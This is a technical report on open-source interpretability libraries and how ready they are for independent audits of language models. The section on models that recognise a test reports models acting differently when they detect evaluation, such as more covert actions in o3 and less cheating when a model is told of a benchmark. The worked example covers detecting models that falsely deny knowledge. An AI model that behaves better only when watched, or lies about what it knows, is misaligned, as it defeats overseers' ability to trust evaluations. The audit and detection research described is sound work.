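# Open-source interpretability tools and their readiness for third-party audits of AI models

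## What would an auditor want from inside a model?

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes between its input and its output. Interpretability tools are software that lets a researcher pause a model partway through a computation, read the numbers it has produced so far, and change some of them before it continues. Many are open source, so anyone may download, inspect and run the code. These tools were built for research, and whether independent auditors could use them to check what an AI company says about its model is a more recent question. The answer depends on what an auditor would need the tools to do.

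### From tokens to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct has 80 of them; it is an open-weight model from Meta, meaning that anyone may download its trained parameters. Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers have two parts. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of overwriting it, so that for every token, at every layer,

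new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output.

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. An activation is any vector the model computes at one layer for one token. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

To read or change an activation, a researcher attaches a hook, which is code that runs when the computation reaches a chosen point and either copies the activation there or replaces it. Most other techniques build on hooks, and Marks and Tegmark (2023) used several of them in *The Geometry of Truth*. They gave Meta's LLaMA-2 models simple statements, such as that the city of Chicago is in Canada, and had the models label them TRUE or FALSE. In a technique called activation patching, they then ran the same text with "Toronto" in place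 of "Chicago", saved the activations, and put them one at a time into the Chicago run. If a swap pushes the answer towards TRUE, the activation at that spot has a causal influence on the answer. Some of the influential spots were over the city's name and some were at the very end of the prompt, as expected. A third group was over the last word and the full stop of the statement, where the model seemed to store a summary of whether the whole sentence was true.

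Marks and Tegmark next built a probe, a small classifier that detects a property from activations. Their probe needed almost no training. They averaged the activations of true statements ($\mu^+$), averaged those of false ones ($\mu^-$), and took the difference, $\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$, as a "truth direction". A new activation $x$ gets the score $\theta^\top x$, and a high score means "true". On the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers classified statements about Spanish vocabulary as true or false with over 95% accuracy.

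Adding $\theta$ to the activations of a false statement is called steering, and $\theta$ is then called a steering vector. On a scale where 1 means the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true ones, steering the 13-billion-parameter model with $\theta$ scored 0.85. A probe fitted to the same statements by logistic regression, a standard statistical method, classified about as accurately, but steering with its direction scored only 0.33. So a direction can sort statements well and still have little to do with how the model arrives at its answer. The statements were simple and uncontroversial, and the experiment could not show whether $\theta$ represents what is true or what is commonly believed.

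A probe only finds what someone has decided to look for. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers don't have to choose a concept in advance. The SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, and researchers then study the texts that activate a feature to try to work out its meaning. Researchers who propose a circuit make a larger claim, that a certain subset of the model's components and connections produces one behaviour. They test it by disabling or patching the rest of the model and checking whether the behaviour survives.

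### Audits and levels of access

A third-party audit is an assessment of a model, or of claims about it, by a body independent of the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides auditing into verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or company. The audits it proposes cover the whole company, including its security and decision-making, so looking inside the model is only one part of such an audit.

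How much of that part an auditor can do depends on access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out the levels that the field now commonly uses:

| Access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and study the outputs |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as token probabilities or certain activations |
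| De facto white-box | Run any internal analysis indirectly, without being able to copy the parameters |
| White-box | Read and change activations and parameters, compute gradients, train the model further |
| Outside-the-box | Study documents, code, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test results |

A gradient measures how much the output would change if a given number in the input or the model changed. Hooks, probes, steering and similar techniques require at least de facto white-box access. An auditor of an open-weight model has this access from the start. Only the developer holds a closed model's parameters, so the developer has to grant access, usually under a private contract.

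Casper and colleagues argue that an audit without such access is weak however well the auditors do it. A language model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so a finite set of queries can reveal failures but never rule them out. An auditor who sees only outputs cannot distinguish the model's behavior from the effects of any filters the developer has added. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain itself helps little, because language models' explanations often do not match the process that produced the answer.

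Their example of what white-box access adds is a test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its user's views. A black-box auditor can tell the model in some chats that the user is conservative and in others that the user is liberal, then compare the replies. A white-box auditor can check whether any classifier can recover the user's politics from the activations. If none can, the model has no information about the user's politics to tailor its replies to. That would be stronger evidence than any number of replies that don't flatter the user, but its strength depends on the classifier, and a weak classifier's failure to find anything shows very little.

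However, Google told European lawmakers in 2021 that testing inputs and outputs would always be a better check on performance than access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but they concede that some of the best attacks on language models are still prompts that people write by hand. They also describe deeper access as "necessary but not sufficient" for rigour. Experiments are needed to show how much it helps auditors in practice.

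### Models that recognise a test

Another argument has become central since 2024. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use, an ability called evaluation awareness, might behave differently in the test, which would make good results weaker evidence than they seem.

It is fairly well established that models internally distinguish tests from ordinary use. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained a probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and ran it over four sets of prompts that researchers use to test for deception. It classed 37% of the prompts in one set as test-like, and 81%, 94% and 100% in the others. The probe may be responding partly to style, since it also flagged ordinary users' maths questions. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar internal direction in all six open-weight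 models that they studied. A second model checked those models' replies for any sign that they knew of a test, and found none in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. For closed models, the evidence comes from the developers. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's measurements on Claude Mythos Preview, where internal readings showed unspoken awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model stated.

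It is less clear whether the awareness changes behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and would gain from deeper access, describes an experiment with OpenAI's o3. When the experimenters deleted remarks about being tested from the model's written reasoning, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. They edited text, not activations, so the result supports deeper access in general more than it supports interpretability tools. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which its author calls tentative, using a task that tempts a model to cheat. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark, cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed.

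OpenAI's data suggest the opposite. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was right and in the other when it was wrong.

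A test can make a model look better or worse than it is, and the transcript will often not show which. This is a good reason to want internal readings, but detecting a model's awareness of a test doesn't measure how that awareness affects its behavior. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's internal readings tied awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, yet the company gave little or no estimate of how the model would otherwise have behaved. Finding out requires suppressing the awareness and running the test again, which Anthropic has done with steering on earlier models.

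### A worked example

Suppose a developer says its model does not feign ignorance, and an auditor wants to check. When the model replies "I do not know the answer," the auditor wants to find out whether the model represents that statement as false while asserting it.

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) carried out essentially this audit on four open-weight models. It defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's own belief, and it defines that belief as whatever the model consistently says when nothing pushes it to lie. This definition distinguishes lying from ignorance, which earlier benchmarks often conflated, as *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) points out. The audit therefore begins with ordinary black-box questioning to establish what the model knows.

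The auditor then loads the model with the same instructions and conversation format that produced the suspect reply. Al Zami and colleagues ran the models remotely, using an open-source library called nnsight to send their code to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service that hosts models.

They then recorded the residual stream at the model's middle layer and averaged it over the tokens of the reply. The choice of layer matters. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found in *Caught in the Act* that probes for deception did no better than chance in early layers, did best in the middle ones and declined slightly towards the end.

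A single reading means nothing until there is something to compare it with. Al Zami and colleagues took 60 questions whose answers the model knew and 60 that nobody could answer, such as unrecorded details of real places. After every question they wrote the same denial into the model's reply. The difference between the two average readings,

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{known}} - \bar{h}_{\text{unknowable}},$$

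gives a "knowledge direction" that owes nothing to the words of the reply, because the words never vary. They then scored real replies along it. For Llama these included 78 lies and 112 honest denials that all consisted of the identical sentence, "I do not know the answer." As a yardstick they scored the same replies along 1,000 random directions.

The direction separated lies from honest denials on two of the four models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. The control for wording was essential because nearly all the lies were denials. In the full set of replies, checking only whether a reply denied knowledge, without using any activations, ranked lies above honest answers 92% of the time. Several of the other directions the team tried had mostly tracked whether a reply was a denial.

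If the direction works on a model, the auditor can report roughly that when the model said it did not know an answer, its activations resembled those it has when it does know. This does not fully answer the original question. It shows that the model has the answer, and so that the denial is false, but not that the model represents its own sentence as false. The known and unknown questions also differ in topic, and the control for wording does not remove that difference. The report should give the exact model, the prompts, the layer, the recipe for the direction, the controls and the error rates. Error rates can be high. When Al Zami and colleagues set six detectors to flag only 1% of honest answers, none caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

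### Six requirements

Each step of the example requires something from the auditor's tool, and these requirements are the standard for judging whether a tool is ready.

1. The tool opens the audited model. A result from a similar model is a poor substitute, given that the same recipe worked on two models and failed on another.

2. It reads that model faithfully. The activations should match those that the model computes when the developer runs it for customers. Some of the lies that Al Zami and colleagues studied came from models with a small add-on trained to make them lie, and an auditor who loaded the model without the add-on would have been examining one that does not tell those lies.

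3. A second auditor gets the same result. On the full set of Llama's replies, lies and honest answers of every kind, one standard probe read at layer 20 mostly ranked the honest answers above the lies. A probe trained the same way but read at the middle layer ranked the set well. Two competent auditors could differ on nothing else and put the same replies in nearly opposite order.

4. The result reveals something true about behaviour. A detector that responds to the phrase "I do not know" can score very well and say nothing about lying.

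5. The tool can run where the developer keeps the model. NDIF worked here because the models were open-weight. With a closed model the code has to go to the developer's servers, or to some other place that the developer trusts.

6. Someone maintains it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the system. The auditor will have to come back, and the tool has to work on whatever model is there by then.

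## How do the main libraries read and change activations?

Al Zami and colleagues' audit relied on one operation, copying the residual stream at a chosen layer while a model ran. Activation patching and steering depend on changing an activation before the model continues. Four open-source libraries can do both: TransformerLens, nnsight, nnterp and pyvene. They all work on models in PyTorch, a programming framework for neural networks. They usually get those models from Hugging Face, a company that hosts model files and publishes *transformers*, a library for running them.

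A small task shows how the designs differ. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers and represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers. Suppose a researcher gives it the prompt "Toronto is a city in the country of" and wants to copy the output of layer 5, then set the last token's vector in that output to zero and see what the model predicts. If the prediction stays the same, the later layers must have rebuilt it from the other tokens. The code numbers layers from zero, so "layer 5" is the sixth layer, and an audit report should state which numbering it uses.

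### Plain PyTorch hooks

PyTorch arranges a model as a tree of modules, one for each layer and each part of a layer. A researcher can write a function and attach it to a module as a hook. Each time the module finishes, PyTorch calls the function with the module's output. If the function returns a value, the model uses that value in place of the original output.

```python
layer = model.transformer.h[5]
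copies = []

def read(module, inputs, output):
    copies.append(output.clone())

def blank(module, inputs, output):
    output = output.clone()
    output[:, -1] = 0
    return output

hook = layer.register_forward_hook(read)
model(**tokens)
hook.remove()

hook = layer.register_forward_hook(blank)
changed = model(**tokens)
hook.remove()
```

The copy is a tensor, a block of numbers, with three dimensions: prompts, tokens, and the 768 numbers for each token. The expression `[:, -1]` selects the numbers for the last token of every prompt.

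This needs no extra library, but it doesn't guard against mistakes. If the researcher forgets the final line, the hook stays in place and every later result comes from a damaged model. The path `transformer.h` works for GPT-2 but not for Llama, whose layers are at `model.layers`. A hook also runs every time its module runs, so `blank` would erase a vector at layer 5 each time GPT-2 generates a new token. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) point out in *pyvene* that plain hooks fail on recurrent models for the same reason, because these models call one module repeatedly as they move through a text.

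The form of the output can also change without warning. Dumas (2025) reports in *nnterp* that layers of Llama and Qwen models used to return a tuple with the tensor as its first item, but return the tensor itself from version 4.54 of *transformers*. Researchers had been writing `output[0]` to unpack the tuple, but on a bare tensor `output[0]` selects the first prompt. The line `output[0][:, -1] = 0`, which used to set the last token's vector to zero, now sets a single number to zero in the vector of every token in the first prompt, and Python raises no error. According to Dumas, the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

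### TransformerLens

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens after he left Anthropic's interpretability team. He was "extremely frustrated" by the open-source tools of the time, according to the project's introduction. Versions 1 and 2 loaded each model's parameters into HookedTransformer, a general transformer implementation with built-in, named hook points. An experiment written for GPT-2 would therefore run on any other supported model.

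Larson (2026), who now leads the project's maintenance, writes in *TransformerLens 3.0* that fitting each new architecture into the library's common implementation took significant work. Any divergence from the Hugging Face version could introduce a bug, and support for new models fell behind the field.

HookedTransformer also rewrote the model's parameters by default, to make them easier to analyse. Before each attention or MLP step, GPT-2 normalises the residual vector: it subtracts the mean of the vector's numbers and divides by their standard deviation, which gives $\hat{x}$, then multiplies by learned scales $\gamma$ and adds learned offsets $\beta$. The next operation multiplies the result by a matrix $W$ and adds a bias $b$. Since

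$$W(\gamma \odot \hat{x} + \beta) + b = \big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\big)\,\hat{x} + (W\beta + b),$$

the library could fold the scales and offsets into a new matrix and a new bias without changing the answer. It also removed the mean from everything that each component writes to the residual stream, which is harmless because the next normalisation subtracts the mean anyway.

The predictions stay the same after these steps, apart from rounding, but the activations do not. If the raw output of layer 5 for some token is $x$, with mean $m$, HookedTransformer gives $x - m\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. A probe with direction $\theta$ then gives the score

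$$\theta^\top (x - m\mathbf{1}) = \theta^\top x - m\sum_i \theta_i .$$

A probe trained on raw activations can give shifted scores on processed ones, and the shift varies from token to token. Two auditors who load the same model and read the same layer could disagree for this reason alone.

Version 3.0, released in April 2026, reversed the earlier design by keeping the Hugging Face model and putting a wrapper called TransformerBridge over it. According to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, when a researcher loads a model, the library first loads the Hugging Face model with its settings and tokenizer, the part that splits text into tokens. It then selects an architecture adapter, code that maps this family's modules onto a few general components such as "block", "attention" and "MLP". Finally, it translates the settings into its own terms and registers hook points with the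 same names on every model.

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
logits, cache = bridge.run_with_cache(prompt)
before = cache["blocks.5.hook_out"]

def blank(activation, hook):
    activation[:, -1] = 0
    return activation

changed = bridge.run_with_hooks(
    prompt, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.5.hook_out", blank)])
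```

The first run returns the model's logits (its scores for each possible next token) and a cache of the activations at every hook point, so the researcher can inspect the activations before deciding what to study. The second run applies `blank` once, and the library then removes the hook. For a Llama model, only the name in the loading line would change.

The bridge leaves the parameters as Hugging Face supplies them, which TransformerLens's migration guide describes as the biggest change in behaviour. Users who want the old processing have to call `enable_compatibility_mode()`. Auditors need that call to repeat a result from version 2, and they should say whether they used it when they publish a new result.

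Old hook names still work as aliases, so `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` now points to `blocks.5.hook_out`. Larson mentions removing the aliases as a candidate change for version 4 and intends to remove HookedTransformer itself then, so the new names are safer for scripts meant to last. The new names still need checking, because the page on model structure describes `attn.hook_out` in one place as the residual stream after attention and in another as an attention hook with the old alias `hook_attn_out`. The stream after attention equals the stream before it plus the attention output, so one hook can't be both. A researcher can find out which it is by reading the hook and comparing its value with that sum.

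The latest version number on record is 3.1.0, from depscope's *transformer-lens*, a listing in a package index from May 2026.

### nnsight

The largest open-weight models need many expensive processors, and a researcher using hooks has to write the experiment on the machine that holds the model. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) presents nnsight, a library designed to let researchers write an experiment on a laptop and run it on another machine.

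Their solution was the intervention graph. The researcher wrote ordinary-looking code inside a tracing context, a block that begins `with model.trace(...)`. The code did not run at once. The library recorded each step as a node in a graph and later joined this graph to the model's own. If $V$ and $A$ are the values and operations in the model, and $V'$ and $A'$ those in the experiment, two sets of connections join them:

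$$\text{getters } \mathcal{G} \subseteq V \times A', \qquad \text{setters } \mathcal{S} \subseteq V' \times A.$$

In the Toronto task, a getter carries the output of layer 5 into the experiment, an operation there sets the last vector to zero, and a setter carries the result back to layer 6. The joined graph may not contain a loop. Layer 8 depends on layer 5, so an experiment cannot feed the output of layer 8 into layer 5 during the same run. Since the graph was only data, nnsight could save it as a text file or send it to a server, where NDIF inserted it into a model already in memory.

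Current versions of NNsight keep the tracing context but no longer use the graph. According to the guide that NNsight publishes for AI coding agents, the library extracts the researcher's code from the block before it runs, compiles it, and starts it in a separate thread, a second line of execution alongside the model. When the code needs the output of layer 5, the thread pauses until the model reaches that layer and a PyTorch hook passes the real tensor to the code. The model then pauses while the code reads or edits the tensor, and resumes when the code needs a value from further along in the model or finishes.

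```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel

model = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)

with model.trace(prompt):
    before = model.transformer.h[5].output.clone().save()
    model.transformer.h[5].output[:, -1] = 0
    changed = model.output.logits.save()
```

Reading and replacing activations takes one run here instead of two. Adding `remote=True` to the `trace` call sends the same experiment to NDIF, if the service hosts the model. This syntax follows NNsight 0.8.4, released in November 2026. The older guide still treats a GPT-2 layer's output as a tuple, so someone who copies its examples into the new version can make the mistake Dumas describes.

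Real tensors make experiments easier to write and debug. The researcher can print a value partway through the run, or use an ordinary `if` to change layer 11 only when layer 5 meets some condition. If the code fails, nnsight rebuilds the error message to point to the researcher's own line. The `scan` mode checks tensor shapes without running the full model.

This design has pitfalls, though. Without `.clone()`, `before` would refer to the same tensor that the next line edits, so the "original" reading would contain the zeros. Without `.save()`, the value disappears when the block ends. The code must also access layers in the order the model computes them. Requesting layer 5 and then layer 2 stalls or fails, because layer 2 has already run. During text generation, a loop over "all steps" keeps waiting for another step after the last one, so nnsight skips any code after the loop and gives only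 a warning. An auditor could fail to notice that a final check never ran.

Dropping the graph may also affect whoever hosts the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrasted their graph with Garçon, Anthropic's internal tool, which lets researchers attach arbitrary code, and they considered this unsafe when several users share one model. nnsight now runs the researcher's Python directly, so a host can no longer rely on the graph's limits and needs some other protection.

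### nnterp

nnsight shows each model with whatever names its programmers chose, so a script for GPT-2 still needs new module paths for Llama. Dumas wrote nnterp as a thin layer over nnsight to remove this difference. When the researcher loads a model, nnterp looks up its architecture, and nnsight's own renaming feature gives the modules standard names close to those of Llama: `layers`, `self_attn`, `mlp`, `ln_final`, `lm_head`. The Hugging Face code underneath stays as it was.

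```python
from nnterp import StandardizedTransformer

model = StandardizedTransformer("openai-community/gpt2")

with model.trace(prompt):
    before = model.layers_output[5].clone().save()
    edited = before.clone()
    edited[:, -1] = 0
    model.layers_output[5] = edited
    changed = model.logits.save()
```

The accessor `layers_output[5]` always returns the tensor, whether the layer produces a tensor or a tuple, and assigning to it puts the new tensor back in the right form. nnterp also runs a few quick tests on loading, such as checking that a change to a layer affects the output. Dumas says these tests caught the *transformers* 4.54 problem on the first day.

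nnsight's rules still apply, including the order of layers, and the original names remain available for anything nnterp doesn't cover. Some of nnterp's features depend on details of the Hugging Face code. For example, to read attention probabilities, which show how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, nnterp has to find a particular intermediate variable, and a Hugging Face release that renames the variable can break the feature. In October 2026, nnterp's package page gave 1.3.0 as the current version and still listed helpers for gradients and for some of attention's internal vectors as future work.

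### pyvene

With the libraries described so far, the researcher writes an experiment as a program. With pyvene, the researcher instead describes the change as a set of named settings. Wu and colleagues call these settings the intervenable configuration, which lists the layers, components and types of change. What they call the intervenable model then adds "getter" hooks, which save activations, and "setter" hooks, which overwrite them.

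```python
import torch, pyvene as pv

_, tokenizer, gpt2 = pv.create_gpt2()
tokens = tokenizer(prompt, return_tensors="pt")
last = tokens["input_ids"].shape[1] - 1
place = {"layer": 5, "component": "block_output"}

reader = pv.IntervenableModel(
    {**place, "intervention_type": pv.CollectIntervention}, model=gpt2)
before = reader(base=tokens, unit_locations={"base": last})

eraser = pv.IntervenableModel(
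    {**place, "intervention_type": pv.VanillaIntervention}, model=gpt2)
changed = eraser(base=tokens, unit_locations={"base": last},
                 source_representations=torch.zeros(768))
```

This is longer than the nnsight version for a single change, and the researcher has to choose the token position in advance. It is better suited to experiments with several changes. In one example, Wu and colleagues ran GPT-2 on "The capital of Spain is". At layer 3, they inserted the activation for "language" from a prompt about the language of Spain and the activation for "Italy" from a prompt about the capital of Italy. "Italian" then appeared among the model's five most likely next words. The researcher can also apply changes in sequence, so that the altered state from one run feeds into the next. For recurrent models, each hook counts the steps and acts only at the chosen one.

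Interventions in pyvene can also have trainable parameters, and Wu and colleagues used this to compare reading activations with replacing them. They gave Pythia-6.9B, an open-weight model, sentences such as "Sarah walked because", which it always continued with the right pronoun. A probe recovered the gender with 100% accuracy from almost every layer and token position. They then trained an intervention to find a direction that flipped the pronoun when they swapped the activations along it between sentences. This worked at far fewer layers and positions. Marks and Tegmark found a similar gap between classifying and steering.

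The settings are data, so the researcher can save them and publish them on Hugging Face with the altered model. A second auditor can then load the same intervention without copying code. The saved settings may not contain the whole experiment, though. In the Toronto task, the second auditor also needs the prompt, the token position and the replacement values, which are all in the call. pyvene's package page listed 0.1.8 as the current version in November 2026.

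### Choosing between them

Speed is little reason to prefer one library over another. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on Llama-3.1-8B with nnsight, pyvene, TransformerLens and an older library, baukit, and all four took between 0.33 and 0.36 seconds for a batch of 32 examples. TransformerLens, then using its old HookedTransformer design, took about 21 seconds to load the model, compared with 4.5 to 6 seconds for the others, probably because it converted the parameters.

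| Tool | Flexibility | Same names on every model? | Debugging | Adding a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hooks | Any module's input or output | No | Ordinary errors, but many silent mistakes | Look up the module names |
| TransformerLens 3 | Any named hook point | Yes | A cache of all hook points to inspect | Write an adapter and test it against Hugging Face |
| nnsight | Any module, and single operations inside it | No | Errors point to the user's line; order mistakes can stall a run | Wrap any PyTorch model |
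| nnterp | Standard parts, with nnsight for the rest | Yes | Tests on loading | List the module names |
| pyvene | Many changes at once, including trainable ones | For built-in model types | Settings are easy to review | Works on any PyTorch model; short names need a built-in type |

Uniform names for a model's parts help in an audit because a second auditor can run the same script on another model and be fairly confident that "the output of layer 5" means the same thing. TransformerBridge and nnterp now both provide uniform names by renaming the parts of a Hugging Face model instead of rebuilding it. To support an unfamiliar architecture in nnterp, an auditor may only need to supply a short list of the model's own names for its layers, attention, MLP and so on. Writing a TransformerBridge adapter takes more work, but it opens more hook points, and the project's test suite compares the result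 with the original model. Larson is building a tool that uses Anthropic's Claude to draft adapters.

nnsight and pyvene are better suited to models that aren't in Hugging Face's format, because they can wrap any PyTorch model. This could matter for a closed model, which its developer may run with private code. The auditor would then have to learn that model's own module names, probably with the developer's help, and couldn't rely on a standard naming scheme. None of the four libraries supports models that run in JAX, another framework for neural networks. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues mention a separate library, Penzai, for JAX models, so an auditor would have to rewrite the experiment or ask the developer for a PyTorch version.

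## Which models can the tools open, and at what size?

An auditor usually has one particular model to examine, so how many models a library supports matters less than whether it supports that one and what "supported" means. The word can mean that the library has code for the model's architecture (its general design), that the model loads without an error, or that someone has run the model through the library and compared the results with the original.

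### What TransformerLens counts

Larson announced TransformerLens 3.0 in April 2026 with support for 48 architectures and 9,000 models. By September, the library supported more than 15,000 models in over 140 architecture families, according to the project's front page, *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*.

These totals only mean that code exists for each model's architecture. According to TransformerLens' *HuggingFace Model Scraper*, the project compiles them with a program that reads the architecture name in each Hugging Face model's settings and lists the model if TransformerLens has an adapter under that name. The program never runs the model. It leaves out most models with fewer than 500 downloads, but it counts each retrained variant separately, so an architecture accounts for about 100 entries on average.

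A model on the list may still fail to load. TransformerLens had an adapter for the MPT family of models and listed 11 of them as verified. But the adapter was registered under the name "MPTForCausalLM", while models in Hugging Face's own format use "MptForCausalLM", so the library rejected every model with the second spelling. The project's test did not detect the fault because it built a model directly in code, without looking up the name. The maintainers fixed the fault in July.

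After a scan on 7 July 2026, TransformerLens had 15,585 supported models, but only 1,109 of them, about 7%, were verified. Larson's April announcement gave no verified total, but it pointed to a compatibility table, TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Models*, where an auditor can look up a specific model's status. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.tools.model_registry.schemas module*, that status is "unverified", "verified", "skipped" or "failed". An unverified model may work well, but the auditor would have to check.

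### What verification covers

The most important test runs the same input through the TransformerBridge version of a model and the plain Hugging Face version, and compares what they compute. Other tests compare the bridge with the older HookedTransformer, if it supports the model, and check that hooks and caches work. Another test uses GPT-2 to score the quality of text the model generates, but only in English.

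Comparing two versions means holding two copies in memory. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.tools.model_registry.verify_models module* assumes by default that each parameter takes 4 bytes, so a model with $N$ parameters needs roughly

$$M \approx 2 \times 4N \text{ bytes}.$$

A model with 10 billion parameters, about the largest the maintainers could test in July, needs 80 gigabytes. A model with a trillion parameters would need 8,000 gigabytes.

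For architectures that exist only in larger sizes, the maintainers tested tiny copies with the same design but far fewer parameters, usually set to random values. In July, this was the only verification for several important families, including Meta's Llama 4 and MiniMax-M2. The full-size models were listed as unverified, with a note that they needed bigger hardware.

Tests on a tiny copy of a model can miss a fault that appears in the real one. Trinity, a family from the American company Arcee, passed every test as a tiny copy. But when the maintainers ran a real Trinity model with 6 billion parameters in compatibility mode, which applies version 2's processing of the parameters, its loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 10.87 instead of 2.34. The processing moves the scales of one normalisation step into the next matrix, which is unsafe for Trinity because it has extra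 normalisation steps. The fault probably didn't show up in the copy because the scales in an untrained model usually all equal 1, so moving them changes nothing. The real model worked correctly without the processing, so the fault would have affected only auditors who turned on compatibility mode, for example to repeat an older result.

The July tests also missed two faults in that mode. It crashed on the GLM family and slightly changed the StarCoder2 family's predictions without raising an error. But a tiny copy of ByteDance's Seed-OSS exposed a fault that might have gone unnoticed in a larger model. TransformerLens had left its wrappers in training mode, in which some models randomly set part of their activations to zero, so two runs on the same input could differ. An auditor should therefore record the library's version as well as the model's status.

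nnterp has a shorter list, but its entries rest on tests of each architecture. Dumas names 26 model classes that he tested, and says that reading attention probabilities did not yet work on four of them. The tests that nnterp runs on loading also check that the activations have the expected shapes and that attention probabilities sum to 1, so an auditor tests the actual model under audit. Dumas describes them as sanity checks, not guarantees, and warns that subtle errors in identifying a model's parts may survive.

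### Mixture-of-experts, state-space, multimodal and quantised models

Most of the largest open-weight models now use a mixture of experts. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5-MoE, from Alibaba, has 256 experts in a layer and uses eight for each token, plus one that processes every token. Both nnterp and TransformerLens can open models of this kind. Seven of the classes on nnterp's tested list are mixtures of experts, although Dumas left access to the router's scores for future work. For Llama 4, TransformerLens has hooks for the router's scores and the combined output, but the selected experts run inside Hugging Face's code. An auditor can therefore see which experts the router favoured, but there is no named hook for what each one contributed.

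State-space models, such as Mamba, replace attention with a fixed-size memory that they update token by token. nnterp's list includes none of these models. Larson described TransformerLens's support for them in April as rough, and in June TransformerLens still left them out of its main verification tests, which assumed a model had a transformer's parts. By September the tests covered Mamba and several hybrids of state-space models and transformers. Mamba has no attention probabilities, so methods that depend on them need a substitute. For Mamba-2, TransformerLens can calculate a matrix that researchers can compare with a transformer's attention.

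Multimodal models process images or sound as well as text. TransformerLens's maintainers verified Qwen2.5-VL-3B on both text and images, but in July about ten other multimodal models had passed only the text tests. TransformerLens also doesn't always provide hooks inside the part of a model that processes images. Its adapter for Mistral's Small 3 models treats that part as a single unit, so an auditor can follow an image's effect on the language layers but can't use named hooks to study how the model recognised what was in the image.

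Quantised models store each parameter with fewer bits to save memory. TransformerLens requires full-precision parameters, and its listing program leaves out checkpoints in the common quantised formats. Mistral's main releases of Ministral 3 use an 8-bit format that failed to load, so the maintainers verified a separate 16-bit release of the 3-billion-parameter model. If a developer serves the 8-bit version to customers, an auditor who uses the 16-bit version is studying a slightly different model.

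### How long new models take

TransformerLens can take months to support a new model. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) covers ten open-weight architectures from January and February 2026 alone. One is from Arcee, and TransformerLens added an adapter for Arcee's Trinity in July. The delay was shorter for Laguna, a family of coding models from poolside. Hugging Face added Laguna to *transformers* on 28 April (Overctrl, *release notes*, 2026), and TransformerLens added an adapter in July. The maintainers tested that adapter on a tiny copy because the published Laguna models were too large for their hardware.

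Both adapters came in one very large update, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is listed as a co-author on most of the changes. The update added dozens of architectures, including many that had lacked an adapter for much longer. Coding agents may shorten the delay, but someone still has to run the real model. After the July scan, 484 architectures on Hugging Face still had no adapter.

An auditor can usually open a new model with nnsight as soon as code to run it exists, or with nnterp after supplying the names of the model's main parts.

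### Why large models are slow

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed the main libraries on an 8-billion-parameter model and found them about equally fast. Differences are larger when a model has to generate many long replies or is too big for one graphics processor (GPU).

Most interpretability libraries run models through Hugging Face's *transformers*. A researcher typically submits a fixed batch of prompts, using trial and error to find a size that fits in memory, and the batch isn't finished until the longest reply is. Companies that serve models to users instead run them on inference engines such as vLLM, which add new requests as old ones finish and use memory more efficiently. These engines can be about ten times faster.

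The largest models also have to be split across GPUs, with each GPU holding either part of every layer (tensor parallelism) or only some of the layers (pipeline parallelism). A hook written for one machine may then copy only a fragment of the intended activation, or fail to locate the layer.

Sparse autoencoders make speed even more important, because researchers need enormous numbers of activations to train them. The interpretability company Goodfire wanted to analyse Kimi K2 Thinking, a very large open-weight model. For a first pass, Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes collecting activations from a single layer for 3 billion tokens, which took up about 33 terabytes after compression. At 100 tokens a second, the collection would have taken

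$$\frac{3 \times 10^9}{100} = 3 \times 10^7 \text{ seconds},$$

or nearly a year. Goodfire used inference engines to reach tens of thousands of tokens a second.

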